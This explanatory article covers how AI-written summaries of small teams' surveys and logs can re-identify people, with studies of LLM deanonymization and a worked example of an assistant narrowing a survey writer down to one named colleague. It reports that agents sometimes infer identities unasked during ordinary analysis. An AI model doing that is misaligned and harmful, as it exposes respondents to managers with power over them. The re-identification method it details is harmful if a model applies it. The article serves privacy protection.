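# How AI summaries about small groups can identify people, and how to prevent it

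## How a summary without names can still identify someone

Organisations often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude to leave out names when summarising a small group's survey comments, support tickets, chat threads or activity logs, so that people can speak freely. The summary can still identify someone through their role, the timing of an event, the task described or their writing style. In a small group, a couple of these clues can leave only one possible person.

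In an invented example, all eight members of a support team answer an anonymous survey, and their manager asks an assistant to summarise the answers. One comment reads, "Since I came back from leave, the Tuesday night deployments keep landing on me." Three of the eight do night deployments and two came back from leave this year, but only one person fits both descriptions. The manager can identify that person using only the rota and the leave calendar.

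### The basic terms

A direct identifier is a detail that identifies a person by itself, such as a name, an email address or a staff number. The comment contains no direct identifiers, but the night deployments and the return from leave are quasi-identifiers, which are details that don't identify anyone alone but narrow down who the person could be when combined. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls this the mosaic or jigsaw effect in its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*

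The candidate list is the known set of people who could have written the comment, here the team roster. The anonymity set is the people on that list who still fit after the reader has used every clue. *Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011) defines a person as anonymous when nobody can pick them out within such a set. In the example, the candidate list stays at eight while the anonymity set falls to one. The rota and the leave calendar are side knowledge, which is anything the reader or the assistant knows about the group from elsewhere.

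Re-identification means linking a nameless comment to the person who wrote it. Attribute inference means working out a personal trait from text that does not state it. For example, if a team member wrote that the six o'clock handover clashes with nursery pick-up, a reader could infer that the writer has a small child without yet knowing who the writer is. The reader can then use this trait as another quasi-identifier, so attribute inference is often a step towards re-identification.

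### How nameless data lost its reputation for safety

For years data holders released records without names and assumed they were anonymous. Sweeney (2000), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called this a "common incorrect belief" in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*. Using 1990 census counts, Sweeney estimated that 87% of the US population were probably unique on three details: five-digit postcode (ZIP code), gender and date of birth. The figure was 53% with town in place of postcode, and 18% with county. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* used the 2000 census and put the postcode figure at 63%. Sweeney's *k-Anonymity* (2002) describes the best-known case, in which a Massachusetts agency had passed on the medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their families without names, believing the records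 were anonymous. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars and looked up the governor, William Weld, whose medical records were in the data. Six voters had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in Weld's postcode.

The remedy that Sweeney proposed is a property called k-anonymity. A dataset has it when every person shares their combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others in the same dataset. The support team, sorted by the two details in the comment, looks like this:

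| Night deployments | Back from leave this year | People |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 4 |

The value of k is the smallest number in the last column, so here k = 1. The writer of the comment is alone in a row, and so is the colleague who came back from leave but works days. Take out the leave column and the rows merge into a group of three and a group of five, which gives k = 3. Take out the night column instead and the groups are two and six, so k = 2. Either way the manager loses something. A summary that mentions only the night work hides the writer among three people, but it also hides the fact that the trouble began with a return from leave, which may have been the useful part of the complaint. (A higher k has limits of its own, since everybody in a row may turn out to have the same secret.)

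The method also assumes, as Sweeney states, that the data holder can tell in advance which details an outsider could link to a name. Film ratings showed how easily that assumption can fail. In October 2006 the rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, and assured the public that only ratings and dates remained. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) treated every rating as a possible clue. Their program compared each record with the few ratings an attacker might know, gave obscure films more weight than popular ones, and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second best. Eight ratings with dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were entirely wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. For 68% of the records,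 two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the Netflix data with the ratings of a few dozen users of the public film site IMDb. They found very strong matches for two of them, which exposed ratings those people had never made public. They could not confirm the matches and offered the result as a proof of concept. They suggested that an attacker without IMDb ratings could learn enough from a casual chat with a colleague at work.

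These attacks took skill and patience, which did much to protect nameless data in practice. Language models have since removed much of the labour. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the Netflix problem with plain-language instructions and no purpose-built algorithm, using pools of 1,000 subscribers. From two deliberately blurred ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original hand-built method. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 managed 53%, so the advantage depended on the model. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could find people's real names. They stripped the direct identifiers, including LinkedIn links, from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and had the agent search the web for each person. It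 correctly named 226 of them, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile and in minutes where a human investigator might need hours. All 338 had originally linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay hidden. By November 2026, some cases no longer required a search. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Iyyer (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews, using only the text of each review.

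Lermen and colleagues point out that the models rely on the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, but at a lower cost. In the team of eight, it never took much skill to work out who wrote the comment about Tuesday nights, but few managers would have cross-checked every comment in a survey against a year of rotas and calendar entries. An assistant with access to those files can do so while writing a summary.

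### Three routes to harm

The simplest way for a summary to expose someone is to repeat an identifying detail. An assistant told to leave out names may well write that "one person who recently returned from leave feels overloaded by the Tuesday night deployments", which omits the name but keeps both quasi-identifiers. Researchers who publish interviews face the same problem. In *Expatriate Nurses’ Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation*, a study of 17 nurses in Saudi Arabian hospitals, the researchers judged that nationality, workplace, speciality and a quotation could together identify a participant. They therefore reported such details only as totals for the whole sample and never attached the combination to anyone's words.

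A summary that is too vague for a stranger to identify the writer can still identify them to a reader who knows more about the group. Suppose the assistant writes only that "one respondent finds the deployment schedule unfair after a recent change in circumstances". A manager who signed that person's return-to-work form in March can work out who it is. The ICO gives a similar case, in which an employee sees an absence statistic and works out that it relates to a colleague on long-term sick leave. The review *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them* describes a worry among interview researchers about "insiders" who know a participant's story. An insider may recognise the participant at once even from a manner of speaking or a particular phrase, which the person redacting the transcript will probably leave in if it means nothing to them.

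The assistant can also work out a name itself. If it can open the rota, the calendar or old email, it has much of the manager's side knowledge and can rule people out in the same way. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes do this unasked during ordinary analysis. The assistant may then state the name, or it may leave the name out but let the conclusion shape what it writes, which is harder to spot. For example, it might infer that three comments come from the same person and merge them into one paragraph about "a team member" who has grievances over leave and nights and a low opinion of the manager. Each comment alone might have fitted several people, but together they fit only one, so the manager can identify that person and attribute all three opinions to them.

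Ko and colleagues masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations and gave them to an agent with web access. Some of the conversations came from an internal group of at most 12 users, and the agent correctly named one member by combining affiliation, research topic, rough location, professional role and the timing of events. The researchers could check the answer because they knew who belonged to the group. For most of the other conversations, the agent found only a broad set of candidates, so this one success is weak evidence of how often it would happen in an office. The agent also had to find its candidates on the open web, whereas an assistant inside a company may have the staff directory.

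### What makes a small group different

Most research on re-identification concerns large public datasets, where an attacker must first find a list of people to match against. Sweeney had to buy one, but the manager of the support team already has one. Because all eight people on it answered the survey, the manager knows that whoever wrote a comment is on the list, and even a blind guess will be right one time in eight. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not be sure that the person they were looking for was in the data, because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers. Their program therefore had to detect when that person was missing.

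The reader of a team summary also knows the members personally. The ICO asks organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who sets out to identify someone using public records, social media, enquiries among acquaintances or an AI chatbot. A manager can identify someone with less effort, because they remember who objected to the new rota in a meeting and who tends to say that things "land on" them. They may even make the connection without meaning to.

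The reader may also have power over the writer. A manager who identifies a survey respondent learns something private, as a stranger who identifies a Netflix subscriber does, but can also change the respondent's shifts, appraisal or pay. One commenter on a video about workplace surveys, quoted by Fortune (2022), said that their "anonymous" complaint about parking costs and bullying came up in a yearly evaluation. This single account is unverified and does not explain how the employer made the link. But the temptation to identify respondents is familiar to people who run such surveys. Deborah Roland, a human resources executive at the outplacement company CareerArc, told SHRM, the Society for Human Resource Management, that "the impulse is very strong" because it is human nature to want to know what people think of you, especially when it is negative.

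All of this can happen even if the manager is wrong. The ICO does not count the mere possibility of an educated guess as a data protection risk, even if the guess turns out to be correct, because data protection law requires a degree of certainty that the information is about one person and not another. A manager can act with far less certainty. Suppose the summary omits the leave but keeps the Tuesday nights, so the anonymity set is three, and the manager settles on the person who argued about the rota last month. If that argument has no bearing on who wrote the comment, there is a two in three chance that the manager has picked the wrong person. That person can't easily clear themselves, because the survey was anonymous and the only colleague who could clear them would have to admit to writing the comment. Software can also pick the wrong person. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested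 matched 226 people's profiles to the right name and 25 to the wrong one, so about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong.

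## Working out what the reader already knows

Whether a summary identifies someone depends on what its readers know, so whoever prepares it has to estimate that before deciding which details to cut. The preparer first lists everyone who will read the summary, including people who may receive it second-hand, and then what each of them knows about the group or could easily look up. The next step is to list the clues in the survey answers or logs. Finally, the preparer goes down the candidate list separately for each reader and estimates who still fits.

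### Readers and their side knowledge

The support team's manager may forward the summary to their own manager or to human resources, and the team may see it too. *Employee listening* (Green, 2026) cites research by the survey company Perceptyx in which 71% of employees said their organisation shares survey results.

Suppose the assistant drops the return from leave and writes only that one person finds the Tuesday night deployments unfair. The number of people who fit that sentence varies with the reader:

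| Reader | What the reader knows | Who still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Head of department who has never met the team | The team has eight members | 8 |
| Colleague who works days | Who does night deployments | 3 |
| Colleague who does nights and didn't write the comment | The same, and that they didn't write it | 2 |
| Manager | The rota, the leave calendar, what people have said in meetings | 3, perhaps not equally likely |

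It is easy to forget that the night workers may read the summary too. Each of them can rule themselves out, so if the manager sees three possible writers of a comment, a night worker who didn't write it sees only two. In a group of two, the person who didn't write the comment knows that the other did. Two of the three night workers could also talk to each other, and if both truthfully say they didn't write it, they know the third did.

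The head of department starts with eight candidates but can cut them to three by opening the rota or asking the manager a casual question. It is safer to assume that readers already know anything they could find out in a few minutes.

An assistant that can search company files also belongs on the list, along with everything its account can open, even if no one expects it to look there. So does software that gives the manager information about the team. Some employers already use programs that track a team's mood through email and the workplace chat service Slack. Anna Tavis, who chairs the human capital management department at New York University's School of Professional Studies, told Green that managers will come to meetings "with almost like a data dashboard of all of the team". If such a dashboard breaks its figures down by person, a manager could see whose messages turned gloomy in the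 week before the survey.

A detail in the answers belongs on the list of clues if at least one reader could match it with something they know. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), which examines search records anonymised under the EU's Digital Markets Act, makes the same point about the text of people's searches: the characteristics it reveals help to narrow the field where an adversary knows them too. The remark about nursery pick-up tells a stranger very little. To a colleague who sees the same person hurry out at six every evening, it is close to a signature. (Writing style can work in the same way.)

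### From clues to a probability

Some clues rule people out, as the night deployments do for five of the eight.

Other clues only make one person likelier than the rest. Suppose a respondent writes that the handover notes are useless, and the manager remembers one team member grumbling about handover notes in meetings. The manager reckons there is a 0.6 chance that this person would put such a remark in a survey, and a 0.1 chance for each of the other seven. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how far the manager's guess should move. The starting figure of one in eight is the same for everyone, so it cancels out, and the probability that the grumbler wrote the remark is:

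0.6 / (0.6 + 7 × 0.1) = 0.6 / 1.3 = 46%

Now suppose the same respondent also wants the weekly meeting moved to the afternoon, and the same team member has been asking for that as well, again with chances of 0.6 and 0.1. If the two clues are independent, the manager can multiply them, which gives 0.36 for the grumbler and 0.01 for each of the others:

0.36 / (0.36 + 7 × 0.01) = 0.36 / 0.43 = 84%

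In a company of 10,000 people, the same two clues would hardly matter. The probability would be 0.36 / (0.36 + 9,999 × 0.01), which is under 0.4%.

More generally, if the clues taken together are r times as likely to come from one person as from each of the others, and there are n candidates, the probability that the guess is right is r / (r + n − 1). This passes 50% once r is larger than the number of other candidates. If each clue favours the same person by six to one, passing 50% takes two clues in the team of eight and six in the company of 10,000, so a workforce more than a thousand times larger requires only four more clues.

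A reader can also combine the two kinds of clue. After using the night deployments to narrow the candidates to three, the manager may recall that one of them argued about the rota last month. If the argument makes that person six times as likely to have written the comment as either of the others, the probability that they wrote it is 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%. An anonymity set of three limits a reader to a one-in-three guess only if all three people seem equally likely to have written the comment.

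Two clues are independent here if, for any given writer, making the first remark makes the second no more or less likely. Suppose the second remark had been that the writer spends the first hour of every shift ringing round for missing details, which repeats the complaint about handover notes. Almost anyone who made the first remark would make the second, so the probability stays near 46%. If the grumbler were still twice as likely as the others to make the second remark, the combined ratio would be 12 and the probability 63%. A manager who multiplies the ratios as though the clues were independent will reach 84% in both cases, and will be far too confident if the grumbler didn't write it.

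When facts are in a record, the people who fit them can be counted directly, without multiplying shares. Three of the eight people work nights and two came back from leave. Multiplying those shares gives an expected 0.75 people who fit both descriptions. The true number could be zero, one or two, depending on the overlap, and only the roster shows that it is one.

The figures 0.6 and 0.1 are guesses about a colleague's habits, and few managers will test them. Changing 0.6 to 0.3 would make the two results 30% and 56%. The calculation is more useful for comparing two wordings or two group sizes than for declaring a summary safe.

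In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) modelled how the share of people correctly identified falls as the number of candidates grows, and checked the model against 476 measured curves. In one illustration, a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100, and 80% in a group of 1,000, would identify only 21% in a group of 10,000. Techniques that recognise people by their writing or by their pattern of phone contacts are very accurate in small groups, but their accuracy falls quickly once groups exceed roughly 100 to 1,000 people. Face recognition loses accuracy much more slowly. A low success rate in a study of thousands of people is therefore weak evidence that members of a team of eight would be hard to identify.

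Rocher and colleagues also give a formula that anyone with a roster can apply. It divides one by the size of each person's anonymity set, then averages the results over the whole group. Sorted by night work and leave, the support team falls into groups of one, two, one and four, and the average is 0.5. A reader who knew both details about every member and guessed at random within each group would correctly name half the team on average. Without the leave column, the average falls to 0.25. An individual's risk can be higher than the average, and in the 0.5 case the person who wrote about Tuesday nights has a 100% chance of being identified.

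### Role

The organisation chart and staff directory show everyone's role, and most colleagues already know the roles. Tiwari, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination*, estimated how often a role would identify someone in organisations of different sizes. They were designing an online advertising system in which an observer can sometimes work out a person's employer from the network address and might also receive a label with the person's seniority and job function. They simulated 150,000 employees and counted how many had no coworker with the same label.

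If the observer knew only the employer, 3.7% of the employees were unique, all of them in one-person firms. If the observer also knew seniority and job function, 16.3% were unique overall, and 75.8% were unique in firms with fewer than 20 people. Across all firms, 37.8% of employees were in an anonymity set smaller than ten.

These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions. Tiwari and colleagues took the spread of firm sizes from US employment statistics, which put 16.2% of employees in firms with fewer than 20 people and 54.1% in firms with 500 or more. Within each size class, they used a distribution that favours smaller firms. They assumed five levels of seniority, with 75% of employees on the lowest and 2% on the highest, and ten job functions of unequal size. They report that evening out either set of shares made little difference. But one-person firms account for about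 23 of the 75.8 percentage points, and nobody needs a clue to identify a firm's only employee. Among people in small firms who had at least one colleague, about 69% were unique.

A real team is also less varied than a random sample of a firm. All eight members of the support team work in support, so job function doesn't help to identify any of them, and they differ mostly in seniority or specialism. The formula behind the simulation still helps to show how common a role must be before it stops singling people out. If a random colleague has a chance m of holding the same role, the chance that nobody else in a group of n people holds it is (1 − m) to the power n − 1. For a role held by one colleague in ten, this is 48% in a team of eight and 0.003% in a firm of 100. In the team of eight, it falls below 5% only if at least 35% of colleagues hold the role.

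The formula is unnecessary when the roster is available. Suppose the support team consists of a team lead, two senior engineers and five engineers. "The team lead" fits one person, "a senior engineer" fits two, and "someone senior" fits three at most. Only a description that fits all eight, such as "a team member", doesn't help the reader work out who the person is. In a team this small, the summary usually has to leave the role out.

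### Timing

A reader can match a time or date against the rota, the shared calendar, the leave records, door-entry logs or the timestamps on chat messages. Many of these records show one name for each time slot. Suppose the three night workers take turns, with one on duty each night, and two other colleagues cover weekends during the day:

| Wording in the summary | What the rota shows | Who still fits |
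|---|---|---|
| "on the night of Tuesday 3 November" | One person on duty | 1 |
| "on a Tuesday night in November" | Two people shared those shifts | 2 |
| "on a night shift" | Three people do nights | 3 |
| "outside office hours" | Nights and weekends | 5 |
| "this year" | Everyone worked this year | 8 |

Removing the date but keeping the weekday adds only one person to those the summary could describe. The reader can still use the rota to narrow the group unless the wording is as broad as "this year", which no longer tells the manager when the problem occurs. "Outside office hours" may be a reasonable compromise if a group of five is large enough.

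Researchers first used mobile phone records to show how revealing times can be. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2013 finding that four approximate places and times were enough to single someone out in location data 95% of the time. The figure varies with the data. In another set of phone records, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and further points raised this to no more than about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

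Creţu and colleagues used the calls and texts of 43,606 phone subscribers to train a program that profiled each person from one week of records showing whom they contacted, when, and for how long. The program then tried to find the same person in records from a different week, in which new codes had replaced everyone's identity. It succeeded for 52% of people when it could also see their contacts' own calls and texts, and for 15% when it could see only the person's direct contacts. After 20 weeks, the higher success rate had fallen from 52% to 24%. *Expanding the attack surface* reports a similar decline for profiles built from people's locations, with accuracy dropping by about 0.93 percentage points for each extra week.

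The closest office equivalent is a chat log with codes in place of names. A reader who knows that one colleague always answers another within minutes, mostly late in the evening, can match the codes to people from the pattern of replies. This may work even if the reader's knowledge of those habits is months old.

More recent studies use activity logs that contain no location data. In *The Third-Party Access Effect*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) used records from an e-book system in which Japanese students read their course materials. They assumed an attacker knows that a student is in the data and knows a few minutes when that student was active. Four such minutes were enough to single out 91.3% of the 752 pupils in a secondary school.

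Ito and colleagues then replaced each time with its date. Almost nobody in the school was still unique, even to an attacker who knew eight dates on which a pupil had been active. The same was true of samples of 2,500 people from two large language-learning services. But in a university class of 51, a few dates still singled out several students. Ito and colleagues think this is because students did not open the materials every day, so each had a distinctive set of active days. Rounding to the day is a common precaution in large datasets, but this result suggests that it can't be relied on in a small one, and the support team is less than a sixth the size of that class.

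If people keep regular habits, a reader who knows someone's routine may be able to identify them without knowing about any particular moment. Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Screen Time*, took logs of when people opened certain apps on their phones, split each person's log into an earlier and a later half, and tried to match the halves. They used only the times of the week when each person tended to be active, in 45-minute slots. The best match was correct for 18.5% of 243 Danish teenagers and 8.3% of 1,467 users worldwide, compared with 0.4% and 0.07% by chance. The right person was among the five best matches for 36% of the teenagers, even though most of them had similar school timetables. In the worldwide group, differences between time zones may have made matching easier. Adding which apps people opened raised the two success rates only to 22% and 15%, so timing alone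 provided much of the identifying information.

Removing calendar dates doesn't always hide when something happened, either. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examines 75 days of location records from Japan in which day numbers replaced the dates. Activity rose and fell with the working week and changed sharply on public holidays and during major events. Only one stretch of the real calendar fitted that pattern, which revealed the date of every day in the data. Workplace events can reveal dates too. If a summary mentions "the night of the big outage", everyone on the team knows which night that was, and the rota shows who was on duty.

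### Task

The ticket queue usually shows who handled each request, and the commit log shows who made each change to a piece of software and when. A description of the work can therefore be as precise a clue as a date, and when a summary gives both, the reader can look up the matching entry.

Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining*, measured how much each kind of detail helps an attacker single out people in event logs. These logs list the steps of a process with their times, and organisations analyse them to find delays and bottlenecks. One log covered 1,049 emergency patients with suspected sepsis at a Dutch hospital. An attacker who knew four of a patient's steps, each with its exact time, could single out any patient in the log. With times rounded to the day, an attacker could single out 31%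 of patients from four steps and 70% from their complete list of steps. With no times, an attacker who knew the steps and the patient's age group could single out at most 9%.

The hospital had shifted the timestamps before releasing the log, so these figures show how distinctive the records were, not that anyone could have found real patients in them. The people in the log are patients, not staff, but Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues note that such logs can also reveal the productivity and work schedules of hospital employees, and that a log of technical incidents could be regrouped by the person who dealt with each one. A support team's ticket queue is this kind of log.

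In the sepsis log, the steps identified few patients once the times were removed, partly because there were only 16 kinds of step and many patients went through the same ones. In two of the other logs, the steps alone still singled out many cases, which Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues attribute to the large number of different activities and the varying length of the cases. For a team, the risk depends on how its members divide the work. If all eight take requests from the same queue, "a password reset" fits everyone, and the summary can safely mention it without the date. If two people moved the billing system to new servers, "the billing migration" fits only those two, and the summary would need a broader term, such as "project work", to cover the rest of the team. If one person does all the database restores, a complaint about restores identifies that person even without a date.

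## Identifying people from the facts they mention

Role, timing and task are clues that a reader can check against work records. People also mention facts about their home lives and earlier jobs, which a language model can use to infer a trait and then look for the person who has it.

### From a remark to a name

Suppose another comment in the support team's survey reads, "The on-call swaps always come out after I've booked half-term, and I still miss the ticket system we had at the bank." An assistant trying to identify the writer would work in four steps.

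It would first extract the clues. Half-term is a British school holiday, so the writer probably has a child at school, or possibly a partner who teaches. "At the bank" points to an earlier job, and "still" suggests the writer left it fairly recently. The on-call swaps don't help identify the writer if all eight people take turns on call.

Next it would propose candidates. With the staff directory and the leave calendar open, it might find three people who fit at least one clue:

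| Candidate | Leave calendar | Earlier job |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Away every half-term | At a bank until last year |
| Joe | Away every half-term | None, joined from university |
| Ruth | No pattern | At a bank until 2019 |

It would then weigh the evidence for and against each candidate. Dana fits both clues. Joe could have written the comment only if he had worked at a bank and the directory left that job out. Ruth's partner might be a teacher, but "still" would be an odd word for a job that ended seven years ago.

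Finally, the model would give a confidence level, perhaps "high" for Dana, with Ruth as a second guess. This level is the model's estimate, not the result of a calculation like the ones in the previous section. It is useful only if the model's high-confidence answers are right more often than its other answers.

### How well models infer traits

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer traits from text. In one of its examples, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

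The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. Two people spent a week reading them and recorded whatever they could infer about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. These readers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the harder cases. The models had only the comments and their dates. GPT-4's first guess agreed with the human readers on 85.5% of the traits, and one of its first three guesses agreed on 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%), with location at 86% and occupation at 72%.

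These percentages cover only the 1,066 traits, out of a possible 4,160, that the human readers were reasonably sure about. That is about two traits per person. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 could infer most of what a careful reader could, not that a model can work out 85% of anyone's traits. Some of the human readers' labels may also be wrong, although two of the readers agreed on 90% of the traits that both had labelled with reasonable confidence.

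The difference in time and cost was bigger. The human readers took 112 hours, which Staab and colleagues priced at about $2,250, while GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

Because the Reddit comments came from real people, the researchers did not release them. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) made a public substitute called SynthPAI. They invented 300 people and had language models write 7,823 forum comments in character, with instructions to reflect each person's profile without stating the traits outright. Forty volunteers who tried to tell these comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-4 was again the most accurate of the 18 models tested, inferring 76% of the traits correctly. Yukhymenko and colleagues think the score was lower than on Reddit mainly because real people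 sometimes state their age or where they live directly.

Scores on SynthPAI have since risen, but not necessarily because models have improved. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% to 88.7% for three methods, all running on the older GPT-4o. The paper tested fewer of the traits and accepted less exact answers, such as the right region instead of the right city.

Their tests on real Reddit histories are more useful to someone preparing a summary, because they show that a few remarks carry much of the risk. For each guess about a person's age or sex, their program cited the posts it used, typically about 3% of everything the person had written. A model could infer the trait from those posts alone 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of randomly chosen posts.

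Newer models still infer some traits much better than others. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored GPT-5.2's inferences about people from their conversations. It gave high scores to 90% of the inferences about which languages people used and 80% of those about their interests, but to only 45% of those about who was in their family. Inferring from "half-term" that someone has a child at school is one of these weaker family inferences.

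A model can also reveal a trait in what it writes, which is the greater concern with a summary. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on recent models in *InferPriv*. They gave an assistant the records of an invented user, including signs of one sensitive trait such as diabetes, and asked it to answer a routine message, for example about a hotel booking. A second model saw only the message and the reply, and made three guesses at the trait.

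When told to protect the user's privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the trait in fewer than 1% of cases. The second model still guessed it in 25%, 16% and 16% of cases respectively, after Huang and colleagues subtracted the guesses that came up even without the sensitive records. A reply might ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The researchers collected five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them gave the trait away, so the rate for a single reply is probably lower. A survey summary can leak this way too. "One respondent would like the on-call swaps before school holidays" doesn't mention children, but most managers would think of the parents on the team.

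### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

Knowing a trait of someone helps to identify them, but isn't enough by itself. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic removed some identifying details from 1,250 interviews and published them. Its software had interviewed professionals about their use of AI. In the 125 interviews with scientists, it asked them to describe a recent research project.

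In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists. A model first picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned a published work. An agent with web search then looked for publications that matched each project, gave reasons for and against each match, and rated its confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Li repeated the search until no new "very high" matches appeared. Seven interviews had a "very high" match, and Li accepted six of them after comparing the interviews with the publications. The project in the seventh had probably not been published yet. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than fifty cents.

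Finding the publication doesn't always identify the speaker. A thesis has one author, but a paper may have several, which leaves the reader with a short list of people. The match can still do harm, since some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described removing details as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

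Lermen and colleagues tested the same set of interviews with their own web-searching agent, which had earlier named 226 Hacker News users. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent gave names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Reports of the two studies quote results out of 24, 33 or 125, which makes the same finding look very different. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to all 1,250 interviews, which adds another total.

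| Study | Interviews counted | Identified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 that mention a published work | 6 | 25% |
| Li | All 125 with scientists | 6 | 5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 that discuss past research | 9 | 27% |
| Lermen and colleagues | All 125 with scientists | 9 | 7% |
| *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* | All 1,250 | 53 | 4% |

The shares of about a quarter apply to people who describe work that anyone can look up. The 5% and 7% apply to scientists in general, and the 4% to professionals of all kinds, although the 4% also includes cases where the agent found only a small set of people, such as a paper's coauthors. *AgentDoxx* (2026) also gives a higher figure of 9.9% for all 1,250, but that counts unchecked candidates from a first pass. None of these studies had a list of the right answers, so they all rely on someone judging that the details match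 too closely to be a coincidence. They also can't count correct names that the agents considered but did not put forward.

### Matching people against a fixed list

A web-searching agent is hard to study, because nobody can easily tell how much of its success is due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system, which chooses from a fixed list of candidates. This is also closer to the position of a manager with a roster. The system has four stages:

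1. Extract: a model condenses everything a person has posted into a short profile of facts, such as their city, profession and hobbies.
2. Search: the system turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks out the candidates whose numbers are closest.
3. Reason: a model compares the closest candidates and chooses the likeliest. In some of the experiments, a stronger model then checks that choice.
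4. Calibrate: the system ranks its matches by confidence and keeps only those above a chosen level.

In the last stage, a stricter confidence level means fewer wrong names but more missed people. This is a tradeoff between precision, the share of identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of all the people whom the system correctly identifies.

In the first experiment, the system tried to match the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people to their accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The researchers had first removed names and links from the accounts. With the confidence level set for 99% precision, the system found 45% of the people. Without the reasoning stage it found 4%, and an adapted version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method found 0.1%. The embeddings were good at producing a shortlist, but a model had to compare the details to pick the right person.

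In the other two experiments, the researchers split each Reddit user's history into two artificial accounts and tried to pair them up again. One experiment split the histories by date. It used 5,000 users with at least 100 comments in each half of their history, left a one-year gap between the halves, and added 5,000 other users as decoys. A model ranked the proposed matches in a tournament, repeatedly judging which of two was more plausible. At 90% precision, the system paired up 67% of the users, compared with 48% without the tournament and 0.4% for a method that used only the forums people had joined.

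Lermen and colleagues summarize their results as up to 68% recall at 90% precision. Recall is close to that figure in the date-split experiment, and in the LinkedIn experiment when the list is cut to 1,000 accounts (68.3%). With all 89,000 accounts, recall in the LinkedIn experiment falls to 55%.

The third experiment was much harder for the system. It had to match what 9,781 people wrote in Reddit's main film forum with what they wrote in five smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 8.5% of the people. It did far better when people had discussed more of the same films in both places, matching 3% of those who had discussed just one and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

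The Reddit results are probably too high for people who keep two separate accounts, because two halves of one account resemble each other more than an official account and a secret one would.

### What carries over to a team of eight

There seems to be no published test of whether a model can match a real team's anonymous comments to its roster. Any estimate of the risk for the support team therefore has to rely on studies of other people, which differ from the team's case in some ways that make identification easier and others that make it harder.

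The short list helps the attacker most, partly because the writer is certain to be on it. Lermen and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this raises precision:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the chance that the writer is on the list. When the writer is on the list, R is how often the system names the right person and W is how often it names the wrong one. When the writer isn't on the list, F is how often it names somebody anyway. Suppose R is 60%, W is 5% and F is 10%. If only one writer in ten is on the list, precision is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.005 + 0.09), or 39%. In the team survey π is 1, so precision rises to 0.6 / 0.65, or 92%, with no improvement in the system.

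When Lermen and colleagues cut the Hacker News list to ten accounts, the system found 90% of the people at 90% precision. That is the closest available figure for a team of eight, but it doesn't predict the result for such a team. The researchers probably tested few people at that size, because the figure is so round. The system also compared a full LinkedIn profile with each person's whole posting history. Ten random Hacker News users are likely to differ far more in city, profession and employer than the eight members of the support team do.

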